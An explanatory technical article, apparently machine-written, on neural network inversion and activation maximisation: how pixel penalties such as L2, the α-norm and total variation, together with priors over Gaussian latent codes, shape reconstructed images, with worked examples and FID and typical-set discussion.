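# Off-manifold images in neural network inversion: why unusual latent codes decode badly and what norm penalties do about it

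## Network inversion, generators and the data manifold

Network inversion is a technique for finding out what a trained neural network retains about the pictures it processes. A researcher records the numbers that some layer of the network computes from a picture, then searches for an image that yields the same numbers. If the search returns something close to the original, the layer kept most of the picture. Often, though, it returns an image that matches the numbers almost exactly but looks nothing like a photograph. The usual remedy is to add a penalty to the search, most simply on the length of the vector being searched for.

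An image with H rows, W columns and C colour channels is a list of H × W × C numbers. Write x for that list and Φ(x) for the network's representation of it, the shorter list that the chosen layer computes from x. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, stated the task as follows: given a target Φ₀, find the x that minimises

ℓ(Φ(x), Φ₀) + λR(x).

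The loss ℓ measures the mismatch, typically as the squared distance ‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖². R is the penalty, or regulariser, and λ sets its weight. The search starts from random noise and uses gradient descent. At each step, a computer works out how each pixel affects the total and moves every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers it.

Activation maximisation uses the same method without a target. It searches for the image x that maximises a(x) − R(x), where a(x) is the response of one chosen unit. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, trace the method to work by Erhan, Bengio and others. They compare it to Hubel and Wiesel's experiments of the 1950s, which found the "preferred stimuli" of cells in a cat's visual cortex by showing the animal one image after another. They also report that, without the penalty R(x), a search for the image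 that most excites the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a copy of the 2012 classifier AlexNet, produces high-frequency noise that the network classifies as a bell pepper but a person would not.

### Many images, one response

Part of the explanation is that the network has far fewer outputs than inputs. CaffeNet takes a colour image of 227 × 227 pixels, which is 154,587 numbers, and its last layer has 1,000 units, so it cannot give every image a different output. It also shouldn't, because a classifier has to ignore changes in lighting and viewpoint. Mahendran and Vedaldi showed five different images recovered from the same 1,000 numbers, all of which produce practically the same network output.

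A network with a two-pixel input shows the mechanism. Let Φ(x) = x₁ + x₂ and let the target be 1. The images (0.9, 0.1) and (100, −99) both fit, as does every other point on the line x₂ = 1 − x₁. The starting point determines which of these gradient descent reaches, because each step changes both pixels by the same amount and leaves the difference x₁ − x₂ unchanged. Starting from the noise (99.5, −99.5), it ends at (100, −99). Larger networks are not linear, but the same thing happens locally, and the starting noise remains in the image along any direction to which the layer does not respond.

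The L2 penalty, R(x) = x₁² + x₂², is smallest on the line of exact fits at (0.5, 0.5), and the search approaches that point as λ shrinks towards zero. With a fixed λ and the squared loss, each pixel settles at 1/(2 + λ). For λ = 0.1 that is 0.476, which gives a response of 0.952 instead of 1, so the penalty makes the match slightly less accurate. The penalty matters even more in activation maximisation, because the unit x₁ + x₂ has no largest value. With the penalty, each pixel stops at 1/(2λ), so the researcher's choice of λ alone determines how large the answer is.

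The answer (0.5, 0.5) is small, but the penalty contains no information about whether it is a natural image. Suppose the two-pixel camera only photographs edges, so that every real picture is close to (0.9, 0.1) or (0.1, 0.9). Then (0.5, 0.5) is a flat grey that the camera never took. Something similar happens with full-size images. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, write that an L2 penalty on pixels produces mostly grey images with a few edges and patches of colour.

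### From pixels to codes

A generator can build facts about photographs into the search. It is a trained network G that turns a latent code z, which is a vector, into an image G(z). To produce a new image, one draws z at random from a simple distribution, usually the standard Gaussian (independent entries with mean 0 and variance 1), and decodes it. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, the generator is trained against a second network that learns to distinguish its images from real ones. A diffusion model starts from pure noise, which serves as the code, and removes a little of the noise at each step.

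With a generator in hand, the search can run over codes instead of pixels:

minimise ℓ(Φ(G(z)), Φ₀) + λR(z).

If Φ leaves the image unchanged, this becomes the problem of finding the code for a given photograph, which people do to edit the photograph. Chen, Zhang and colleagues review this work in *Image Inversion* (2025) and report that interest has moved from GANs to diffusion models. They note that searches over GAN codes may include extra penalty terms to keep the code within the generator's distribution.

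Nguyen and colleagues give two reasons why searching over codes should work better than searching over pixels. Changing one entry of a code alters many pixels together in a coherent way, whereas a pixel search alters each pixel separately. The search can also return only images that the generator can produce. This second reason is weaker than it sounds, because the results depend heavily on which codes the search may use.

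Inversion can fail in two ways, depending on whether the search runs over pixels or codes. In a search over pixels, any array of numbers is allowed, and only R distinguishes a photograph from static. The typical bad result is an off-manifold image, one far from the region where natural images lie. In a search over codes, the problem starts before decoding, with an out-of-range code, one unlike the codes the generator received in training in its length, direction or pattern of entries. Training never constrained the generator's output for such a code, so the decoded image may well be garbled.

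A crude generator for the two-pixel camera is G(z) = (0.5 + 0.2z, 0.5 − 0.2z), where z is a single standard Gaussian number. About 95% of codes lie between −2 and 2, and these decode to pixels between 0.1 and 0.9. But the two pixels always add up to 1, so every code meets the target, including 497.5, which decodes to (100, −99). Searching over codes still allows this bad answer, but makes it easier to recognise, because 497.5 is an extremely unlikely value for a standard Gaussian.

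A penalty z² rules that code out and selects z = 0, which decodes to the grey (0.5, 0.5) again. The most probable code therefore gives an image that the camera never takes. Montavon and colleagues point out that, in general, high-probability codes need not map to high-density images. A better generator could assign very few codes to the greys, but a continuous one must still pass through them between one kind of edge and the other. So an in-range code doesn't guarantee a natural image, and an out-of-range code might decode well by luck.

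### A penalty is a prior

The choice of R can look arbitrary. Bayes' rule gives it a meaning. Suppose the target is the representation of some unknown image plus Gaussian noise of variance σ² in each entry. The probability of seeing Φ₀, given the image x, is then proportional to exp(−ℓ), with ℓ = ‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖²/2σ². Suppose also that before anyone looks at the target, the probability of x is proportional to exp(−λR(x)). This is the prior. Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

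p(x | Φ₀) ∝ exp(−ℓ) · exp(−λR(x)) = exp(−[ℓ + λR(x)]).

The right-hand side is largest where the bracket is smallest, so minimising loss plus penalty finds the most probable image under that prior. Leaving out the penalty amounts to assuming that all pixel arrays are equally probable beforehand, which makes (100, −99) as credible as (0.9, 0.1).

The prior over codes is known because whoever trained the generator chose it. A standard Gaussian code with d entries has density (2π)^(−d/2) exp(−‖z‖²/2). The negative logarithm is ‖z‖²/2 plus a constant, so the matching penalty is R(z) = ‖z‖²/2 with λ = 1. A larger λ assumes a Gaussian of variance 1/λ, which is narrower than the one used in training. If the loss is the squared distance without the division by 2σ², the same objective becomes ‖Φ(G(z)) − Φ₀‖² + σ²‖z‖², where the weight σ² reflects how much mismatch the researcher attributes to noise.

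Activation maximisation has the same interpretation when the unit represents a class c. Montavon and colleagues replace the L2 penalty with a density model p(x), which they call an expert, and maximise log p(c | x) + log p(x). Up to a constant, this sum equals log p(x | c), so the image that maximises it is the most probable image of that class. Nguyen and colleagues show that with a zero-mean Gaussian as the expert, each search step multiplies the current image by (1 − λ) and then adds the gradient of the class score.

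An L2 penalty can be a poor prior. On pixels, it assumes that images are Gaussian noise around a mean image, which is false. On latent codes, the Gaussian assumption is true by construction, but the most probable code can still be unrepresentative, because in high dimensions nearly all Gaussian samples lie far from zero, in what is called the typical set. A prior can also be too strong. Montavon and colleagues warn that a density model fitted too tightly to some data will dominate the search and hide the classifier's mistakes. For checking a model, they would accept a prior that does little more than favour natural colours. Nguyen and colleagues similarly worry that with a powerful prior, nobody can be sure whether a feature in the image comes from the prior or from the network under study.

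Learned priors are now standard in image restoration. *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (Zilberstein, Segarra and colleagues, 2026) treats tasks such as deblurring as recovering an image x from y = Hx + noise, where H is a known linear operation. The two-pixel network is an example, with H adding the pixels. Most current methods take the prior from a diffusion model, which supplies the gradient of log p but not the density p itself, and they approximate the likelihood in ways that bias the result. Zilberstein and colleagues train a model that gives the normalised density directly.

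### The data manifold

The term "off-manifold" presupposes that natural images occupy a thin, curved sheet inside the space of all pixel arrays. In *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2024) explicitly assume that the data lie on an unknown surface of dimension d*, smaller than the dimension D of the surrounding space. Such a surface has zero volume in that space. They give several arguments for this assumption. Pixels drawn at random will never, in practice, form a photograph, while slightly deforming a photograph still produces one. Learning an arbitrary distribution in D dimensions takes a number of examples exponential in D, so the success of generative models suggests that the effective dimension is much lower. Direct estimates also put the dimension of image datasets orders of magnitude below the number of pixels.

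Those estimates of intrinsic dimension are rougher than the argument implies. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) applied eight methods to the same 6,742 images of the handwritten digit 1, each with 784 pixels. Seven gave values between about 8 and 15, and the eighth gave 85. All are far below 784, which supports the loose form of the manifold hypothesis, but they differ too much to establish the dimension.

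Images may also lie on more than one manifold. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) cites evidence from Brown and colleagues that different classes of image lie on disconnected manifolds with different dimensions, much like the two kinds of edge in the two-pixel world.

The most serious challenge to the idea that natural images lie on a low-dimensional manifold comes from Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*. They trained a network to output the log probability of an image, using ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. Their entropy estimate for greyscale images implies that only about 10⁵¹⁸⁰ of the 10⁹⁸⁶⁰ possible pictures are natural. They also measured the local dimension around individual images by adding noise and computing how much of it the best possible denoiser would leave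 in place, since denoising removes noise that points off the manifold but not noise along it. Simple images on blank backgrounds had neighbourhoods of low dimension, but those of densely textured images had nearly the full 4,096 dimensions over a wide range of noise levels. It is therefore not obvious that a picture of gravel or foliage lies on a low-dimensional manifold at all, and "off-manifold" is best taken as shorthand for "far from anything resembling the training data".

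### Measuring closeness to natural images

The commonest yardstick is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced. It compares two sets of images. A classifier called Inception-v3 turns each image into 2,048 numbers. For each set one computes the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of those numbers, and then

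FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. With a single feature the formula reduces to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², the squared gap in means plus the squared gap in standard deviations. Lower is closer. Heusel and colleagues checked that the score rises steadily as one adds noise, blur, black rectangles or swirls to real images, or mixes in images from another dataset.

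FID is computed over a set of images, so an inversion that returns one image has no FID. A reliable value takes tens of thousands of images. FID also compares only means and covariances. If the features were raw pixels, a Gaussian distribution centred on grey, with the same covariance as the two-pixel camera's edges, would score zero against them. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) calls FID a Gaussian proxy for a true distance between distributions. The features are also a weakness, because training for recognition makes a network insensitive to differences in texture and sharpness that people notice at once, as *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) points out.

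FID is no longer informative for the best generators. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, report that real ImageNet validation images score 1.68 against the training set, while many recent generators score about 1.5 or lower, even though their images are still clearly distinguishable from real ones. They reached 0.72 by training a generator directly on the distance. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) uses "sign reversal" for changes that improve individual images but increase the distance. Large differences in FID are still meaningful, but small ones between good generators probably are not.

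Density models can score a single image. Guth and colleagues found that two of their networks, trained on separate halves of the data, assigned nearly the same probabilities once each had seen 100,000 images. However, the models give higher probabilities to images with less detail. Probabilities among ImageNet test images differ by a factor of about 10¹⁴⁰⁰⁰, with sparse pictures at the top and dense texture at the bottom, and a flat grey square scores very high. A search that maximised this density would therefore drift towards blank pictures. Real photographs are rarely blank because textured images, though each is far less probable, are much more numerous. Density models also face a numerical problem if images lie on a surface of zero volume. The density there is infinite, and Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues prove that likelihoods in high dimensions must then become unstable.

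Realism can also be measured by asking people. In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) showed more than 1,000 paid participants single images, some real and some from 41 generators, and asked them to judge whether each was real or fake. Across 207,000 responses, no existing metric correlated strongly with the human error rate, which is the share of judgements that were wrong. Diffusion models usually fooled people most, but FID often ranked GANs above them. Replacing Inception-v3 with DINOv2, a network trained without labels, removed most of the disagreement. Human judgement is the natural standard for realism, but it measures only realism, so a generator that copied its training photographs would do very well. The result also depends on the task. Stein and colleagues criticise a parallel study in which observers had no practice,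 didn't know the training images, and had to decide whether pictures were "photo-realistic", a term people can interpret in several ways.

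## Reconstructing an image pixel by pixel from a network's features

Mahendran and Vedaldi tested pixel penalties on every layer of a network that closely copies AlexNet. The network is old, but the experiment shows what a penalty costs in accuracy at each depth. They counted each small operation in the network as a layer, which makes 20. The first, conv1, applies 96 filters, each 11 pixels wide, at steps of four pixels. The last, fc8, outputs the 1,000 class scores. For each layer they minimised

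‖Φ(σx) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + λ_α R_α(x) + λ_V R_V(x).

The first term is the squared feature error divided by the squared length of the target. At any layer, it equals 0 for a perfect match and 1 for an image whose features are all zero, so a given penalty weight has roughly the same effect throughout the network. The vector x is the image minus the average training image, scaled down to a length of about 1. Multiplying x by σ, the average length of natural images in a training set, restores the normal scale before the image enters the network. This matters mostly for the first few layers, whose response depends on pixel values being on their usual scale.

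The gradient descent uses momentum, so each step follows a weighted average of recent gradients. After a few hundred steps, the step size drops tenfold, and the descent continues until it converges.

### Keeping pixels in range

The first penalty is the α-norm, R_α(x) = Σ|xᵢ|^α, with α = 6. The L2 penalty has the same form with α = 2, but the higher power has a very different effect.

Mean-subtracted pixels normally lie between −B and B, with B = 128 in most implementations. Mahendran and Vedaldi chose the weight so that an image with every pixel at the edge of this range would have a penalty of about 1:

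λ_α ≈ σ^α / (HW · B^α).

Let v = σxᵢ be a pixel's distance from the mean in ordinary grey levels. The factors of σ then cancel, and each pixel adds (v/B)⁶/HW to the objective. For a 227 × 227 image, HW is 51,529. A pixel halfway to the edge of the range adds 1/64 as much as one at the edge, so ordinary contrast adds almost nothing. A single pixel at ten times the range adds 10⁶/51,529, or about 19, which is far more than a perfect match to the target could take off the objective. With α = 2 and the same scaling, that pixel would add only about 0.002, so the search might well keep it if it made the match slightly better.

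The experiments used λ_α = 2.16 × 10⁸. This value is so large because x has a length of about 1, so the sixth powers of its entries are tiny. Solving the formula for σ gives σ ≈ 19,000, which means a typical pixel is about 49 grey levels from the mean. This is plausible for photographs.

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, explain why the search needs a limit on pixel magnitude. In a network with normalisation layers, rescaling the whole image leaves the output unchanged, so the loss does not determine the contrast. In a network without them, the response grows in proportion to the pixel range, so activation maximisation could increase the range indefinitely. In this later version they also imposed a hard cap at twice the typical pixel magnitude, but pixels still tended to saturate without the soft penalty.

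### Smoothing between neighbours

A limit on each pixel does not rule out static, since random noise can stay within the normal range. The second penalty, total variation, therefore acts on differences between neighbouring pixels:

R_V(x) = Σᵢⱼ [(xᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − xᵢⱼ)² + (xᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − xᵢⱼ)²]^(β/2).

For colour images, the sum runs over each channel separately. Total variation is zero for a flat image and very high for static. The exponent β determines what kind of change is penalised least.

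With β = 1, the standard form of the penalty, Mahendran and Vedaldi found isolated bright or dark spikes in the reconstructions. AlexNet subsamples the image, so the features constrain some locations more tightly than the pixels between them. The search has to reach certain values at those locations and can fill in the rest with whatever keeps the penalty low. Suppose one location must rise to 1 above a flat background. With β = 1, raising only that pixel gives a penalty of about 3.4. A cone of the same height with a radius of ten pixels has a slope of 0.1 over about 314 pixels, so its penalty is about 31, roughly nine times as large. With β = 2, the spike's penalty is 4 and the cone's is about 3.1, so the smoother shape is penalized slightly less.

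Raising the exponent β from 1 to 2 also blurs edges. If a row of pixels rises from 0 to 1 in a single step, the penalty is 1 for either exponent. If it rises in ten steps of 0.1, the penalty is still 1 with β = 1 but falls to 0.1 with β = 2. The β = 2 penalty therefore favors ramps over sharp edges, and the reconstructions look washed out.

Mahendran and Vedaldi accepted the blur and used β = 2. Exponents below 1 better match the differences between neighbouring pixels in natural images, which are mostly small and occasionally very large, but they make the spikes worse and the reconstructions less natural.

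Mahendran and Vedaldi also proposed a rule for the weight of this penalty, λ_V ≈ σ^β/(HW(aB)^β), where a is a small fraction, such as 1%, that relates the size of typical gradients to the pixel range. With σ ≈ 19,000 and β = 2, this would give about 4,300. The experiments used weights of 0.5, 5 and 50, so the rule can only have been a rough guide. They chose among the three partly by how the pictures looked. They decided against tuning the weight on feature error alone because they wanted images that people could interpret.

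### Accurate features, unnatural pictures

The test set was 100 photographs from the ImageNet validation data, which the network had not trained on. Mahendran and Vedaldi measured the distance between the features of each reconstruction and those of the original, then divided it by the average distance between the features of two different photographs in the set. An error of 100% means that the reconstruction's features are as far from the original's as those of an unrelated photograph typically are. They kept the α-norm weight fixed and varied only the weight on total variation.

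| Layer | Error, weight 0.5 | Error, weight 5 | Error, weight 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 (layer 1) | 10.0% | 20.2% | 40.8% |
| conv3 (layer 9) | 14.5% | 14.4% | 25.6% |
| conv4 (layer 11) | 14.9% | 13.3% | 23.3% |
| conv5 (layer 13) | 12.6% | 15.4% | 25.7% |
| fc6 (layer 16) | 12.4% | 14.2% | 18.6% |
| fc8 (layer 20) | 5.3% | 5.9% | 8.5% |

At conv1, the error quadruples as the weight rises from 0.5 to 50. This layer outputs 55 × 55 × 96 = 290,400 numbers, nearly twice as many as the image contains, so even slight smoothing of an edge changes the features. At fc8, the same increase in weight adds only 3.2 percentage points to the error. Many different images nearly match the 1,000 class scores, so the search can move to a smoother one with little increase in error.

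At conv4, the error falls slightly when the penalty weight rises from 0.5 to 5. If the search always found the true minimum, a heavier penalty could not reduce the error. The searches with the weakest penalty probably stopped before reaching the minimum, and some smoothing seems to have made the problem easier to solve.

Mahendran and Vedaldi preferred a weight of 0.5 for the first six layers, 5 for the next six and 50 for the last eight. With these settings, the average error was between 8.5% and 25.7%. Their method had an error of 28% on HOG, an older hand-designed summary of the edges in an image, so the network was no harder to invert than HOG, despite its depth.

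At fc8, the penalty weight they judged best gave the largest feature error of the three. When they lowered the penalty considerably for the deepest layers, the inversions remained very accurate but, judged by eye, had "barely any resemblance to a natural image". Anyone who selected reconstructions by feature error alone would therefore choose the weakest penalty and get the least natural pictures, because feature error measures how well an image matches the target inside the network, not whether it has left the data manifold.

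The predicted class is not a reliable check either. In the 2016 paper, Mahendran and Vedaldi measured how often the network gave a reconstruction the same class as the original photograph. With a suitable penalty weight, the rate stayed above 80% in most cases, and the matches included deep-layer inversions that looked plainly odd. They also restarted the search from 24 noise images for each photograph. Except under the strongest penalty, the standard deviation of the feature error was about 0.02 or less, so there was almost no reason to prefer one reconstruction over another on that basis.

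They therefore tried a measure that does not depend on the network. They compared how often image gradients of each size occur in each reconstruction and in the original photograph. Strong penalties brought the two distributions closer at intermediate layers but made little difference at the deepest ones. This is weak evidence of naturalness, because the total variation penalty acts directly on gradients and ought to change their statistics. A study with 13 people provides more independent evidence. The participants found reconstructions with some penalty easier to interpret than those with none.

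Early layers preserve nearly the whole image, so very different images should rarely share the same features. Mahendran and Vedaldi suggest that the exceptions require structured high-frequency noise, which is very unlikely to occur in photographs. With β = 2, total variation in effect penalizes high spatial frequencies, so it suppresses this noise. As Mahendran and Vedaldi gradually removed the penalty, random high-frequency patterns took over the reconstruction.

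The penalties do not restore the arrangement of objects, though. When Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed a photograph of a flamingo from the network's deepest layers, they got several copies of the bird, or parts of it, at different positions and sizes. The image was not a realistic photograph, even though its pixels were in range and its surfaces were smooth.

### The L2 penalty and the grey image

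Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, had earlier used a simpler penalty for activation maximisation. They searched for the image I that maximises

S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²,

where S_c(I) is the score for class c in a network similar to AlexNet. The search began at the zero image, which stands for the average training image, and they added that average back at the end. They maximised the raw score instead of the probability that the network computes from it, because the search can also raise a probability by lowering the scores of the other classes. When they tried the probability, the pictures were less distinct.

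The penalty can be read as a Gaussian prior in which every pixel is independent and has variance 1/(2λ), although Simonyan and colleagues do not present it that way. The most probable image under this prior is the training average, a nearly featureless grey. The match with Bayes' rule is only approximate, because a raw class score differs from a log probability by a term that depends on the other classes.

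The preference for grey also follows from the gradient. At a maximum, the gradient of the score must balance the gradient of the penalty, so ∇S_c(I) = 2λI, or

I = ∇S_c(I) / (2λ).

Each pixel departs from the average value in proportion to its remaining influence on the score, so a pixel with no influence stays at the average. If only a few edges and textures affect the score strongly, the rest of the picture is close to grey, as Montavon and colleagues observed.

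Under the α-norm with α = 6, a pixel's departure from the average is proportional to the fifth root of its influence. A pixel with 1/32 of another's influence therefore departs half as far, whereas under L2 it would depart only 1/32 as far. The sixth power is much better than L2 at stopping extreme values but much worse at removing faint noise. This helps explain why an objective that uses the α-norm also needs total variation.

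### Fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, repeated the search by Simonyan and colleagues to find out how confident the network was about the resulting images. They started from the average ImageNet image, added a little noise, and followed the gradient of the class probability until it reached 99.99%. The images were mostly unrecognisable. Adding regularisation made them more recognisable but slightly lowered the confidence, the same trade-off Mahendran and Vedaldi found at fc8.

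They also generated images with an evolutionary algorithm, without using gradients. The algorithm repeatedly picked an image, altered it at random, and kept the result for any class in which it scored higher than every earlier image. They compared two ways of representing the images. With the direct encoding, the algorithm altered pixels independently, starting from static. With the indirect encoding, it altered a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetric shapes and repeated patterns.

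Both methods easily fooled LeNet, a small network that recognises handwritten digits. In fewer than 50 generations, the direct method produced static that LeNet classified as each digit with 99.99% confidence. The direct method was much less effective on ImageNet. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across the 1,000 classes was 21.59%, although 45 classes reached at least 99%. The indirect method reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, similar to the network's confidence on natural images.

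The indirect images contain clues to their classes. The one for "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, and the one for "starfish" combines orange with the blue of water. Someone who knows the label can often see the connection, but would not guess the label from the picture. In many cases, removing some copies of a repeated pattern slightly lowered the network's confidence. Nguyen and colleagues took this as a sign that the networks learn local features more than the overall structure of objects.

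Some of the images fooled more than one network. AlexNet gave the same label to 20.7% of the images evolved for GoogLeNet, a more accurate classifier, far above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. When Nguyen and colleagues retrained the ImageNet network with an added "fooling images" class, its median confidence in newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. Retraining the digit network did not help, even after 15 rounds.

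Nguyen and colleagues' main explanation is that a classifier learns the probability of each label given an image, but not the probability of the image itself. Because it must assign every possible array of pixels to some class, the region it labels "baseball" can be far larger than the part that photographs of baseballs occupy, and a strange-looking image deep inside that region can still get a high score. They suggested that a model of p(x), the probability of an image, could flag such cases, but the generative models of 2014 could not handle datasets like ImageNet. Density models like the one by Guth and colleagues now can, at least for small pictures, but they give high probabilities to blank images, which limits their use as a simple penalty.

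### Why smooth images can still be unnatural

Pixel penalties would probably have blocked the static, but they are much less suited to the indirect fooling images. Those images have pixel values in the normal range, and many consist of clean shapes and regular patterns, so their total variation may be no higher than a photograph's. Smoothing an image that shows only red stitching would not add the rest of the baseball.

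The L2 penalty and the α-norm add up contributions from individual pixels, so shuffling a photograph's pixels into static leaves both unchanged. Total variation distinguishes the photograph from the static, but it compares only adjacent pixels. Cutting a 227 × 227 photograph into 16 squares and rearranging them therefore changes total variation only along the cuts, which touch about 5% of the pixels. Blurring the cuts removes most of the added penalty, but the subject is still scrambled.

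Like the L2 penalty, total variation with β = 2 corresponds to a Gaussian prior, but with correlated neighbouring pixels. Random samples from that prior would look like cloudy texture and would almost never contain a flamingo, because the penalty encodes nothing about beaks or legs. All three penalties are zero for a uniform image at the training average. Any recognisable object in a penalised reconstruction must therefore come from the network's features, which is useful for studying the network. However, the features often do not specify how the parts fit together, and the penalties cannot supply that information.

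Researchers still use these penalties. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, applied them to sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that re-express a layer's activations as a combination of features, with only a few strongly active for any one image. Flovik trained one on the last pooling layer of ResNet-18, an image classifier fine-tuned on ten ImageNet classes. To visualise feature l, he started from noise and searched for the image that maximises

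φ_l(x) − λ_L2‖x‖² − λ_TV TV(x),

where φ_l(x) is the activation of the feature and TV is total variation with β = 1.

Flovik also shifted, rescaled and rotated the image at random before each step, so a pattern had to activate the feature under all these changes. The shifts may reduce the spikes that Mahendran and Vedaldi found with β = 1, because the subsampled locations no longer fall on the same pixels at every step. Mahendran and Vedaldi had adopted random shifts themselves by 2016 and reported that the shifts counteract subsampling and give crisper images.

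For a feature associated with golf balls, the search first produced circular shapes and then objects with a golf ball's dimpled texture. Flovik shows this one example and does not measure how natural it looks. He checks the interpretation by mapping which parts of real photographs activate the feature, so the evidence for calling it a golf-ball feature includes both real and synthetic images.

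## What a generator draws from codes of unusual length

A generator learns from its training photographs how a beak joins a head, which pixel penalties don't encode. But it only learns to decode the kinds of codes it receives during training, and a search without a norm penalty often ends at other codes.

Each step of GAN training decodes a batch of random codes and adjusts the generator's weights to make the images more convincing on average. A code that the training distribution practically never produces is practically never in a batch, so training doesn't correct its image. The generator can still decode it, because it accepts any vector with the right number of entries, but the image depends on the architecture and on weights trained on other codes.

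### Scaling a code

Most GAN generators alternate linear layers with ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The last layer usually applies tanh, an S-shaped function that maps any number into the range from −1 (black) to 1 (white), with 0 as mid-grey. The generator's output is then G(z) = tanh(f(z)), where f(z) denotes the values that enter the tanh, called the pre-outputs.

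Suppose the layers multiply by weights and do nothing else. For any positive number c, a linear layer with weights W gives W(cz) = c·Wz, and ReLU(ca) = c·ReLU(a). The factor c passes through every layer, so

f(cz) = c·f(z) and G(cz) = tanh(c·f(z)).

A pixel with a pre-output of 0.3 has a brightness of tanh 0.3 = 0.29. Tripling the code's length raises the pre-output to 0.9 and the brightness to 0.72, and a code ten times as long gives a brightness of 0.995, almost pure white. At a tenth of the original length, the brightness is 0.03, almost mid-grey. In this kind of generator, lengthening the code pushes every colour channel towards its extremes and shortening it fades the picture to grey. Neither change rearranges the picture, because pixels lighter than mid-grey stay lighter than mid-grey and darker ones stay darker.

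Most real generators also have biases, which are constants that a layer adds to its output. At the origin, the biases alone determine the image, so it need not be grey. For very long codes, the biases become negligible and the pre-outputs again grow in proportion to the length, so the image still saturates. Biases can also change what the image contains. For example, a unit that computes ReLU(a − 5), where a lies between about −3 and 3 for ordinary codes, outputs 0 for all of them. If a code with a = 2 becomes three times as long, a rises to 6 and the unit outputs 1. Because ordinary codes never activate the unit, training did not correct what the later layers do with that signal.

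The effect of normalisation depends on where its statistics come from. Batch normalisation subtracts a mean from each unit and divides by a standard deviation. After training, both are usually stored constants, so the layer acts as a fixed rescaling plus a bias, and long codes still saturate the output. Other kinds of normalisation compute the statistics from the activations for the current image. The division then cancels the factor c, and without earlier biases z and 3z decode to the same image. StyleGAN, a later family of GANs, normalises the code itself. These effects follow from the algebra, but none of the experiments below varies biases or normalisation separately, so the size of each effect in a trained generator is unclear.

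### How long Gaussian codes are

Many generators use codes with d = 512 entries. Under a standard Gaussian, the square of each entry has mean 1 and variance 2, so the squared length ‖z‖² has mean 512 and standard deviation √1024 = 32. The length is therefore about √512 = 22.6. Near this value, dividing a small change in the squared length by 2√512 = 45.3 gives the approximate change in length, so the length has a standard deviation of about 32/45.3 = 0.7. Nearly every code has a length between 20.5 and 24.7.

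*Aligning Latent Geometry for Spherical Flow Matching in Image Generation* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact mean length as √2·Γ((d+1)/2)/Γ(d/2), which is very close to √(d − ½). Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The variance of the length is d minus the square of this mean, and it approaches ½ as d grows.

Some papers misstate the variance of a code's length. Leśniak, Sieradzki and Podolak (2018), in *On Latent Distributions Without Finite Mean in Generative Models*, derive a general formula that gives ½ for Gaussian codes, but they report the variance as 1. Plumerault, Le Borgne and Hudelot (2020), in *Controlling Generative Models with Continuous Factors of Variations*, write that the variance tends to zero, but only the spread relative to the mean length does, falling from 18% at d = 16 to 3% at d = 512.

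The Gaussian density is nevertheless highest at the origin, where it is e²⁵⁶, or about 10¹¹¹, times its value at a typical code. Training practically never draws a code from near the origin because that region has so little volume. The space at distance r from the origin grows as r⁵¹¹. Going from half the usual length to the full length lowers the density by a factor of about 10⁸³ but increases the space by a factor of about 10¹⁵⁴. The full length is therefore about 10⁷⁰ times more probable than half the length, and the chance of drawing a code less than half the usual length is below 10⁻⁷⁰.

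The typical set makes this precise. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, take the definition from information theory. A point is typical if its information content, −log p(z), is within a small number ε of the average information content, which is the entropy of the distribution. For a standard Gaussian, −log p(z) is ‖z‖²/2 plus a constant, and its average is d/2 plus the same constant. The condition becomes

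½|d − ‖z‖²| ≤ ε.

At d = 512, ‖z‖²/2 has a standard deviation of 16, so ε = 48 accepts nearly all samples. The accepted codes form a shell with radii from 20.4 to 24.7. Nalisnick and colleagues illustrate the idea with a Gaussian over images, centred on a uniform grey picture, which is the most probable image even though every sample looks like static. They also cite a model trained on pictures of clothing that gave an all-black image the highest density of any image tested, although nobody saw the model generate one.

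### Penalties on length

The L2 penalty λ‖z‖² has its minimum at the origin. With λ = ½ it matches the Gaussian prior exactly, so the problem comes from optimizing for the single densest code, which is very different from a typical sample.

A linear example shows how far the penalty can shorten a code. Suppose the target determines 128 of the 512 entries but not the other 384. With a small λ, the search recovers the 128 entries almost exactly and sets the rest to zero. The code's length is then about √128 = 11.3, half the usual value. Without the penalty, gradient descent would leave the 384 entries at their random starting values, and the code would have an ordinary length.

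The second remedy restricts the search to codes in the ball ‖z‖ ≤ √d, with no preference among them. A simple way to enforce this is to rescale a code to length √d whenever a step takes it outside. If the best match is longer than √d, the search ends on the surface of the ball, where ordinary codes lie. If the best match is deep inside, the limit has no effect. The boundary is also rather arbitrary, since it excludes the nearly half of all Gaussian codes that are slightly longer than √d but allows very short codes that almost never occur in training.

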